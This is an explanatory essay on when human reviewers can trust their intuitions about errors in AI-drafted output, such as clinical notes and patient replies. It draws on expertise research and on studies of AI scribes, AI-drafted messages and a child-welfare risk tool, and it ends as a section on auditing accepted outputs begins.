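# When reviewers' intuitions about flawed AI output can be trusted

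## When expert intuition is accurate

People review much of what AI systems produce before anyone acts on it, including draft legal clauses, code, and clinical summaries and advice. A reviewer often senses that an output is wrong before she can identify the error, and must then decide how much to trust that feeling. Psychologists have studied the intuitions of chess players, clinicians, firefighters, nurses and stockbrokers since the 1940s, and they now have a fairly specific account of when an expert's intuition is accurate.

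In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist reviews an AI system's draft answers to doctors' questions about medicines. One draft explains how to switch an elderly patient from one blood thinner to another. The prose is clear and the doses look ordinary, but something about the draft bothers her, and she finds nothing wrong when she rereads it. Here, *unease* means sensing that an output is wrong before being able to say why, and *calm* means the absence of unease after reading an output. She feels uneasy about this draft but felt calm about the previous thirty. Her unease may be evidence of an error, and her calm may be evidence that the earlier drafts were sound, but either feeling could also come from tiredness or from a dislike of the system's style.

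### Intuition as recognition

Simon (1992) wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. He compared this to recognising a friend. We know the face at once, but we could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick out the same person.

A *cue* is any feature of an output or its context that a reviewer can notice, knowingly or not. The pharmacist's cue might be a dose that is normal in itself but odd for a patient of that age, or a phrase that real guidelines never use. If Simon was right, people who recognise something should be expected to have trouble explaining how, so the pharmacist's failure to explain herself does not count against her. But people also have unexplained feelings about things they know nothing about, so it does not count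 in her favour either.

Much of the evidence for this account came from chess. Grandmasters quickly spot the most promising moves, which mediocre players often don't consider at all. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment in which chess masters and novices glanced at a board and then tried to recall it. The masters did better when the pieces stood as they might in a real game, but they had no advantage on random boards, because the many patterns they had learned came from real games.

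### Two research traditions

For decades, two groups of psychologists studied professional intuition and formed opposite impressions of it. Gary Klein belonged to one, naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at work. Daniel Kahneman helped found the other, which studies heuristics (mental shortcuts) and the biases they produce. The two men spent several years looking for the exact points on which they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they had found few.

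Klein's formative research was on firefighting commanders. He and his colleagues found that the commanders usually came up with only one option, though they had expected commanders under time pressure to compare two. The commanders recognised the type of fire, thought of a plausible action, imagined carrying it out, and then did it, modified it or moved on to another.

The case closest to the pharmacist's is that of nurses in neonatal intensive care. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborns before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, interviewing the nurses about particular incidents to identify the cues they had responded to. They found a range of cues and patterns, some of them not yet in the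 nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian later confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), a follow-up study, suggests one reason why the nurses had struggled to explain their judgments. It looked at a bowel infection that kills 20 to 40 per cent of the infants who get it. The early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. Nurses have to watch for cues that mean little individually but suggest trouble when they occur together, so they can't point to a single cue as the reason for their concern.

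However, interviews about remembered incidents do not show how many infants worried a nurse but turned out to be well. A recent systematic review, *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, found eleven papers in which senior nurses used intuition to recognise that a patient was deteriorating, and it stresses the value of this when vital signs are still in the normal range. But the review covers nurses' perceptions of their own skill, and finding out how often their intuition was right requires a different kind of study.

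The heuristics-and-biases tradition had run that kind of study from the start. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the judges had. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review from 2000 of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65.

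Expert intuition fails partly because experts are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements and tested both on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model used no information that its clinician lacked and only applied the clinician's policy the same way every time, so the clinicians must have been losing a good deal of accuracy to inconsistency.

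As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and came away from each interview convinced that he could tell how the candidate would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were close to worthless. He still felt convinced after learning this, and he named the feeling the illusion of validity.

### Valid cues, and a chance to learn them

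Kahneman and Klein concluded that each tradition was right about the people it had studied, and that the difference lay mainly in the settings where those people worked. An intuition counts as skill only if the setting contains valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

For a reviewer, *cue validity* is how reliably a cue goes with real errors. More generally, a cue's validity is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on who is judging. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, so it makes sense to trust an experienced fire commander's intuition about a floor. It makes sense to distrust an experienced trader's intuition about a stock, even if the trader sounds much like the commander, because there is very probably no public sign of where a share price will go next. Traders who found such a sign would already have moved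 the price. A cue can be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker players lose some hands they played well, but the cues are real and skill improves their bets over time.

The opportunity to learn consists of prolonged practice with *feedback*, meaning information about whether past judgements were right. Kahneman and Klein say this feedback should be rapid and unequivocal. The amount of practice needed varies enormously. Chess mastery takes 10,000 hours by a common estimate, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples.

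Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because they work from reliable cues and find out within a day whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler cite a study in which it rained on 90 per cent of the occasions when forecasters had given a 90 per cent chance of rain. For many other kinds of judgement, people who are 90 per cent confident are right about 70 per cent of the time. Clinical psychologists may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed, and in several studies experienced clinicians diagnosed no better than students.

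Feedback can be worse than none when it teaches people wrong intuitions. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a setting where this happens a *wicked environment*. His example, retold in Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were plain. He believed he could recognize the disease by the look of the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue with his fingers, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions always came true because he was infecting the patients. He did well by the tests above because he had long practice and clear outcomes that agreed with him every time. But he couldn't see what would have happened if he hadn't touched the patients' tongues. Reviewers of AI output have a milder form of this problem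 whenever they learn what happened only to the outputs they flagged.

The psychologist James Shanteau had reached much the same view by sorting professions. In *Competence in experts* (1992) he argued that decision researchers and cognitive scientists disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different ones, the former in behavioural fields such as clinical psychology and the latter in static fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

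| What Shanteau found | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
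| Both, depending on the task | nurses, physicians, auditors |

The occupations in the top row mostly involve things that stay the same, predictable outcomes and good feedback. Most of those in the middle row involve trying to predict what people will do.

These conditions are easy to apply too generously. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on using experts to evaluate AI, cites both Shanteau and Kahneman and Klein, and suggests that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment may meet the conditions. Yet Shanteau lists intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Both claims could be true, since the paper refers to tasks within a field and Shanteau lists whole occupations, but someone would have to show that each task meets the conditions.

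The bottom row of the table shows why intuition should be judged task by task. Kahneman and Klein use *fractionated expertise* to mean skill in some tasks of a job but not others, and they think it is the norm. An auditor may be expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting routine temperature and rainfall than hail. A job title doesn't show where a professional's skill ends, and professionals find it hard to tell for themselves.

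### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein say that correct intuitions feel no different from those produced by a crude heuristic. They illustrate this with a puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents, which comes to mind as easily as a correct answer would. The answer is 5 cents. Quick addition would expose the mistake, but about half the students at the most selective American universities got it wrong, as did up to 90 per cent elsewhere.

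People's confidence often depends much more on how consistent the available information is than on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can leave them very confident. This should concern anyone who reviews AI output, because a fluent, internally consistent answer can be wrong throughout, and a reviewer may trust it only because it is coherent.

A reviewer's calm is also suspect when she feels it because she has stopped looking for errors. This can result from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Kahneman and Klein mention it in connection with people who supervise algorithms, who become more passive and less vigilant once the algorithm is making the decisions.

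A reviewer's sense that something is wrong is somewhat more trustworthy than her sense that nothing is. The reason lies in a distinction the two authors make in passing, between noticing that something in the outside world breaks a familiar pattern, which experts can be good at, and judging whether one's own intuition is sound, which people generally do badly. When the pharmacist senses that a draft is off, she may be doing the first. When she goes on to think "and I'm usually right about these", she is doing the second, and she needs a record of past cases to support that judgment.

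### Objections and refinements

Several later studies challenge the claim that people get no internal signal when they make an error. The review article *Bias and Conflict* argues that people who give a biased answer at least implicitly detect that it conflicts with logic or probability. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) used the bat-and-ball puzzle to test whether this detection is at all conscious. Participants produced their own answer in one study and chose between the tempting answer and the correct one in another. Questionnaire responses showed a subtle uneasiness in people who had answered wrongly.

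An experiment on the "Moses illusion" comes closer to a reviewer's work, because the error is in someone else's text. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two and don't notice that it was Noah. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (Beucler, 2025) found that people who missed the false word were still less confident in their answers, even when they had little chance to deliberate. Both their success and their sensitivity to the error tended to depend on how close the false word was in meaning to the right one. Errors that are close in meaning to the truth are presumably harder to sense, and many of the errors in fluent text are of this kind.

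These findings weaken the claim that nothing inside a person distinguishes a good intuition from a bad one. I don't think they overturn the practical advice, if only because the people who showed the signal had still given the wrong answer.

The conditions also come in degrees, and nobody has said how much validity is enough. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but are well above the hopeless cases. The same may be true of reviewing AI output. It is also hard to establish a setting's validity independently of how well experts perform in it. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts found that they forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein take that consistent failure as a sign that the events were unpredictable. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on already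 having the experts' results. Anyone who wants to apply the conditions in advance has to find the cues first or test the people.

Larrick and Feiler loosen the requirement for personal feedback. People can learn from others which mushrooms are poisonous, and medical students study the results of thousands of earlier cases before they see patients. A group can gather knowledge and pass it on, although each learner still needs practice with clear answers to use it quickly and reliably. This is the most hopeful of the refinements for reviewers who get poor feedback on their own judgments.

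A list of cues can help novices but hinder more experienced people, however. In a study of skin diseases that Larrick and Feiler describe, trainee doctors diagnosed photographs more accurately when they had first read a list of the features present. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, with or without the photograph, than with the photograph alone. They apparently had a routine for attending to the relevant features, and the list, which included irrelevant ones, disrupted it.

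### Expertise in a subject and expertise in AI errors

The most important refinement for the pharmacist comes from Hogarth and colleagues, who compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which she applies what she learned. If the two match apart from random noise, the environment is "kind", and accurate intuition is possible. If they differ systematically, it is "wicked", even when the original lessons were true. For example, a personnel manager may correctly learn which test scores go with good work, then misjudge applicants because the local university has lowered its admission standards and the applicants have changed. People tend to assume that the settings match, and adjusting for a mismatch takes a kind of self-knowledge they may not have.

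The pharmacist learned her trade on prescriptions and advice written by people. Suppose that over fifteen years she has learned to recognise the mistakes of tired junior doctors, such as a misplaced decimal point, a forgotten allergy, or a hasty note that leaves out a step. Some AI errors may look like these, and her experience should help her catch them, but others may not. An AI draft can seem unhurried and complete and still rest on a guideline that does not exist. In her experience, such advice usually came from a colleague who knew the subject, so the draft would reassure her when she ought to be uneasy.

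Writers on AI oversight recognise this distinction, at least in outline. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations usually give the job either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the relevant cues must be accessible, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Knowledge of medicines clearly helps an overseer interpret cues, but it may help less with noticing them, and it cannot help if the draft contains none.

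A reviewer also can't count on noticing when she is outside her expertise. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) criticises existing safeguards, such as prompts to stop and reflect, for assuming that users recognise when they aren't competent to evaluate an output. Fractionated expertise, in which a professional is skilled at some tasks in her field but not others, gives good reason to doubt that assumption. The pharmacist is an expert on blood thinners by any ordinary standard, but she may not be an expert on the errors an AI system makes about them. That depends first on whether those errors leave signs she can recognise in the text.

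## Whether the errors leave signs a reviewer can notice

A reviewer can partly judge how reliable her unease is before anyone tests it. She can list the errors that would do real harm in her work and ask what signs, if any, each would leave and where she would have to look for them. If an error leaves no sign in the draft or the documents around it and doesn't conflict with anything she knows, her unease can coincide with it only by luck, and a lack of unease is no evidence that the error is absent.

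The pharmacist's list might begin with these errors, all of which could occur in the draft about switching blood thinners:

| Error | Example | What she could notice | What she needs besides the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | One starting dose in the first paragraph, another in the summary | Two statements that can't both be true | Nothing |
| Conflict with a record | Advice that assumes healthy kidneys, for a patient with kidney disease | A mismatch with the patient | The record, or a memory of it |
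| Odd citation | A guideline that does not exist | An unfamiliar title, or a date that doesn't fit | Knowledge of the guidelines, or a search |
| Missing item | No mention of the blood test that should come before the switch | Perhaps that a usual step is absent | A firm idea of what belongs there |
| Plausible false detail | A wrong but ordinary-looking gap between the last dose of one drug and the first of the other | Usually nothing | The correct figure |

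Contradictions should be the easiest of these errors to sense, because both conflicting statements are in the text, but many still read smoothly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, uses contradictions that a language model wrote and inserted into scientific papers. Human raters read 50 of them and judged that 34 per cent lacked coherence from one sentence to the next. In those cases, a reader might sense that something was wrong before identifying the conflict. The raters found no such flaw in the other two thirds. Genuine mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, since inserting a sentence into a finished passage tends to disrupt it.

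A reviewer can notice that an output conflicts with a record only if they have the record or remember the facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, give an example from their audit of three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call can see at once that this is impossible, but the examination will look ordinary to a colleague who reads the note a month later.

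A pharmacist who knows the real guidelines may notice that the title of a made-up one seems slightly off, and anyone can search for it. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which lists fabricated references among the errors of language models, found that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. An evaluator who counts citations without reading them will count a made-up one in the answer's favour.

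### Omissions and plausible details

Omissions matter because AI systems make so many of them. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) read 11 scripted consultations aloud to two commercial AI scribes and found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83 per cent of one product's errors and 54 per cent of the other's. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger evaluation by Asgari and others, which covered nearly 13,000 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45 per cent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent.

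AI-drafted replies to patients have the same problem as notes. Researchers at Dartmouth used 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors to compare these drafts with what physicians would write. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often ran too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. They also skipped follow-up questions, though a reply without them can still read as complete.

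Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find. A clinician has to recall a detail of the consultation to notice that it is missing, perhaps after seeing several more patients, whereas she only has to recognise a problem in the text in front of her to find a wrong statement. If intuition is mostly recognition, as Simon argued, it helps much less with omissions because there is no text to recognise as wrong.

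This argument is reasonable, but Biro and colleagues did not test it, and the evidence about human readers is mixed. Fox and colleagues found that AI systems acting as judges were much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content, which they explain by noting that an omission leaves no text to point at. But they also cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. Perhaps experts do better than the argument implies because they read with expectations. Unlike a newcomer, a pharmacist who has planned hundreds of these switches expects a blood test at a certain point, and its absence may bother her before she works out what is missing.

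Some omissions also leave a trace in the remaining text. To build their test set, Fox and colleagues tried to delete single facts completely from clinical notes. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In one of their examples, the examination section lacks a finding that the doctor's conclusion still relies on. A reviewer could catch this by checking what supports each conclusion. But an AI system that omits a fact from the start may not leave such a trace.

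Some omissions are not worth worrying about. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions and one invention. Six physicians also wrote notes by hand for the same cases, and in 21 of the 36 relevant notes they left out the same item as the AI system. The invention was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it from their AI-assisted notes, and the least experienced one left it in.

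A false reason is harder to catch than an error about a concrete thing such as a splint, because a reader can ask whether the patient has a splint. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record. The summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease, which is often why doctors increase a dose. A clinician caught the error by reading the full record, which showed that the dose was increased because the patient had tolerated the existing one, and that the repeat blood test had not yet taken place.

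The examples in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* are similar. One summary described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker, and another reported an abnormal scan as normal. In 15 instances the model filled in text that the researchers had redacted from the original note, in one case with "headache". Headache is a believable entry in an emergency record, and language models are good at producing text that is likely in context. A reviewer's lack of suspicion is very weak evidence that such a detail is correct, because she would have reacted the same way to the true one.

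### Fluency, length and tone

Even when an error does leave a sign, other features of the text may reassure the reader. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information *processing fluency*, and research going back to the 1990s shows that people often treat it as a cue to truth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that this habit used to make some sense. Polished prose took education and editing, so it was an imperfect sign of a competent writer. Generative AI can now produce it with almost no effort, which makes polish a much less reliable sign, but readers may still respond to it as they did before.

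Zhang and colleagues showed 81 people accurate summaries and fluent fabrications. Without other information, participants rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the accurate summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of this size could miss a slight ability to tell the two apart. But the same people distinguished them clearly when the researchers added a correct indicator of how much evidence supported each summary, so inattention probably doesn't explain why they couldn't do so without it.

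Longer explanations also make people trust answers more without helping them tell which are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. One experiment varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The researchers also measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones, by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that came with only a statement of certainty, which is no real difference.

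Tone also affected people, who trusted answers that began "I am sure" more than those that began "I am not sure". The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, but the default explanations did not convey this to readers, who scored about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence, readers' judgements improved. Tone can therefore be a valid cue if developers match it to the model's confidence, but a reviewer can't assume that they have. The models in these experiments are now old. Most of the participants also had no special knowledge of the questions, so a pharmacist reading about medicines may be less easily swayed.

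A later experiment suggests that seeing an AI answer raises people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer made people between 5.6 and 7 percentage points more accurate. Their overconfidence rose by 7 points, or by 14.1 points if they also saw the model's stated confidence. When the model was only 80 to 90 per cent confident, its answers did not improve accuracy but still made people more overconfident.

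A wrong answer can be more convincing than a right one. When participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) saw answers without explanations or sources, they agreed with 78.2 per cent of the wrong answers and 67.2 per cent of the right ones, and they spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, and they warn that the result probably reflects that choice, so it doesn't show that wrong answers are generally more persuasive. But when a false answer matches a common misconception, a reviewer who shares that misconception will feel less uneasy about it than about the correct answer.

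AI drafts of medical messages are often long and warm, which reassures people, but a draft can have these qualities whether or not its advice is safe. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one, the AI replies were about three times as long as clinicians' replies, and in several others evaluators found them more empathetic. In a study of replies to cancer patients, about 7 per cent of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

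### Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages

Biro's group tested physicians on drafts of this kind in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave each 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the replies were flawed. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and each one got past at least 13 of the 20. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four.

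Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not convey the urgency of symptoms that suggested a blood clot. The fourth gave the parent of a sick child information about stomach viruses but did not mention diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, although the child had textbook signs of it. Only five physicians flagged that omission. Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent each draft unchanged.

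In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani do not say which patient records the physicians could consult. A chart could have helped, for example by showing that a child had diabetes, but the physicians probably didn't need one to notice these four errors. The misspelling was visible in the text. The patients' own messages contained the signs of the clot and the ketoacidosis, so a physician could have noticed that the reply did not fit the symptoms. The vaccination advice, however, had presumably once been correct, so it would look wrong only to someone who knew the current guidance.

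Most physicians therefore missed errors that left signs. Biro and Ratwani suggest several reasons, including automation bias and the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it is usually right, as this one was in 14 of 18 drafts. They took these explanations from earlier research and did not test them in this study. In the survey afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75 per cent called them safe to use, which fits these explanations.

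The study is small, with four errors in a simulated inbox. It measured only corrections, so a physician who felt uneasy about the stomach-virus reply, reread it, found nothing wrong and sent it would count as having missed the error. The results also don't show how often physicians felt uneasy about the sound drafts. The study is good evidence that experienced doctors can let serious errors through, but it can't show whether they felt no unease or felt it and sent the replies anyway.

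### Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

An older example was more encouraging. Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw through the end of 2017 with the scores they should have seen.

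Staff considered more than the displayed score when deciding which calls to investigate. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30 per cent of the rest. If they had followed the tool blindly, the two rates would have been the same. Social workers' later decisions support the staff's choices. When they visited families in that score range, they accepted more than half of the understated cases for services, but only 15 per cent of the others.

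After the tool arrived, staff investigated more of the cases it rated as high risk and fewer of those it rated as low or moderate, so they had not simply ignored it.

Staff were less successful with scores that overstated the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only among the highest displayed scores. For the most serious ratings, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls with such a rating and 57 per cent of the calls that received it by mistake.

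One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that the two errors leave different signs. When a score is too low, the family's history may contain something that plainly doesn't fit it, such as a string of earlier reports. When a score is too high, the worker has to notice that nothing in the history justifies it, which is like spotting an omission. Caution may also contribute, since overlooking a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

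De-Arteaga and colleagues think two circumstances probably helped. Staff could still hear the caller and open the underlying records, which held the correct information even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it. The researchers could not vary either circumstance, and they ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

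The study recorded which calls staff investigated, not what they felt, so it can't show that experienced staff sensed that a number was wrong. A worker could have produced the same pattern without ever suspecting an error, by reading the file carefully, forming her own view of the danger and giving the score only moderate weight. "Error" here also refers only to a miscalculated score, and a correctly calculated score is still a prediction.

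### Comparing the two studies

The physicians missed most of the errors, while the hotline staff seem to have compensated for many of theirs. The groups differed in too many ways to attribute this to any single factor. The physicians were editing prose that someone might send as written, whereas the hotline staff saw a number with no explanation. The staff were also making real decisions about children, while the physicians knew they were in an exercise. The staff had practised without the tool, but most primary care physicians have presumably also answered patients without AI help, so that experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

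Access to other evidence probably isn't the whole explanation either. The hotline staff had extensive records, but the physicians had the patients' messages, and two of the four errors conflicted with those messages. How reviewers use such evidence may matter more, though neither study tested this. A hotline worker has to understand the call to do her job, and the score is one more thing to consider. A physician with a finished reply in front of her may interpret the patient's message as the reply does, for example by seeing a child's vomiting as a sign of a stomach virus.

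The studies also measured different things. Biro's group counted flawed drafts that physicians failed to correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared rates of investigation, and staff could have had good reasons not to investigate a call even if its score was too low. The figure of almost 60 per cent is therefore not a share of errors caught, and comparing it with the physicians' one third would be misleading.

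### When a draft "sounds like AI"

Sometimes a reviewer's unease is about who wrote a text, not whether it is correct. The pharmacist might dislike a draft because it has the even, slightly padded style she associates with chatbots. She may be right about the style, but every draft in her queue comes from the same AI system, so if they all sound that way, the style can't help her find the few that are wrong.

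In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied what people mean when they say, unprompted, that a book is AI-generated. He collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found 36 that made this accusation. Eight relied mainly on prose style, seven relied mainly on shallow content, and seven offered no evidence. Only two relied mainly on factual errors. Two of the accused books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so their reviewers were almost certainly describing writing they found formulaic.

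Readers were also more likely to blame AI for a book's faults when the book was about AI. In reviews where readers complained strongly about shallow content, they also suspected AI authorship 13 per cent of the time for books about AI, compared with 4.4 per cent for books on non-technical subjects such as gardening or history. The two groups of books differed in other ways too, and some of the books about AI may have contained more AI-generated text. Still, AI is an obvious explanation for a reviewer who spends all day with AI drafts, and she may blame it for any text she finds dull.

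However, the reviews that suspected AI also complained more about factual errors than other critical reviews did, even though errors were seldom their main evidence of AI authorship. One reviewer of a herbal guide wrote that its author did not exist and that it had photographs of the wrong plants. In a market that mixes careful books with hastily generated ones, signs of AI authorship might well go with mistakes, because the same lack of care produces both. Dibia did not check whether the books were AI-generated or whether the alleged errors were real. This reasoning also would not apply to a queue in which one system writes everything.

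People also disagree about what AI writing looks like. Some of Dibia's reviewers cited bad grammar as a sign of AI, but he notes an earlier study in which frequent users of language models took flawless grammar as a sign. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers usually found the AI text easier to read than the human one, yet tended to assume the more readable text was human. When people believe AI wrote something, they may mark it down regardless of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by people.

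*Beyond Imitation* had raters judge 50 passages that each contained a contradiction. The raters thought that only four sounded obviously AI-generated, but that 17 broke the flow between sentences. At least 13 passages therefore had a flaw that a reader could notice but did not sound obviously AI-generated, so a reviewer checking only for AI-sounding prose could have missed them.

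## Whether reviewers learn when they were wrong

A reviewer can use a sign of an error only if she has learned what it means, and learning that takes rapid and unequivocal feedback, as Kahneman and Klein said. To check how well her job provides it, she can pick a few dozen outputs from last month and write down what she later heard about each one, how soon, and whether she had flagged or accepted it. She will probably have heard nothing about many of them, usually the ones she accepted. If the missing feedback were spread evenly across her decisions, it would only slow her learning, but when it mostly concerns outputs she accepted, it can leave her badly wrong about how good she is.

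### Hearing only about flagged outputs

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth argued that people have great confidence in their judgement, despite much research showing it to be fallible, partly because they see only some of the outcomes of their decisions. In their 1981 review article, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, they ask how anyone could assess the performance of rejected job applicants. An employer sees only how the people he hires do. If most do well, he may credit his skill at choosing them, though a strong pool of applicants or good training could explain it equally well.

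Machine learning researchers call outcomes of this kind *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where judges can learn whether the defendants they released reoffended, but not whether the ones they detained would have.

A person who reviews AI output usually gets feedback only on the outputs she flags. Someone looks into a flagged output and tells her the result, but she hears about an accepted one again only if something goes wrong and someone traces the problem back to her. As a result, she never learns about most of the errors she let through, much as an employer never learns about the good applicants he turned away.

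Suppose the pharmacist reviews 2,000 drafts, of which 100 contain an error. She feels uneasy about 60 of the flawed drafts and 285 of the sound ones, and she flags all 345. Her colleagues check these thoroughly and confirm the 60 errors. The other 40 flawed drafts go out to doctors, and four of those errors are later discovered. She now knows of 64 errors and caught 60 of them, so she believes she catches 94 per cent. Her true *hit rate*, the proportion of flawed outputs that make her uneasy, is 60 per cent.

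Even a reviewer with no skill would get flattering results. The table compares the pharmacist with two others who read the same drafts and, like her, learn of one in ten of the errors they miss. One ignores her weaker doubts and flags fewer drafts, while the other flags 345 drafts chosen at random.

| Reviewer | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Misses she hears about | Share she thinks she catches |
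|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist | 60 | 40 | 4 | 94% |
| One who flags less | 40 | 60 | 6 | 87% |
| One who flags by lottery | 17 | 83 | 8 | 68% |

A long run of accepted drafts without complaints proves little either. Of the 1,655 drafts the pharmacist accepted, 1,615 (almost 98 per cent) were sound. But 95 per cent of all the drafts were sound, so accepting drafts by lottery would do nearly as well.

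The pharmacist hears about 285 of her false alarms but only 4 of her misses, so she might conclude that she worries too much and start ignoring her weaker doubts. If she then caught only 40 errors, like the reviewer in the second row, she would probably spare her colleagues many pointless checks. But twenty more flawed drafts would reach doctors, and she would hear about only two of them.

The feedback a reviewer gets on the drafts she flags is only as reliable as the way they are checked. Suppose she flags a draft that gives a wrong but ordinary-looking interval between taking two drugs, and a colleague only rereads it. He finds no error, so she counts her flag as a false alarm even though her unease was justified. After enough cases like this, she would learn to ignore a valid cue.

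The few missed errors a pharmacist hears about are not a representative sample. A doctor puzzled by an error may call the pharmacy the same day. But the pharmacist may never learn about an error that slightly raises a patient's risk of bleeding, because patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed anyway.

### Auditing a random sample of accepted outputs

A reviewer who knows that outcomes are missing can't simply correct for them in her head. Hogarth and colleagues point out that the right correction depends on what is missing, and that it is unclear how to make it even in principle. Checking some of the accepted outputs is more practical.

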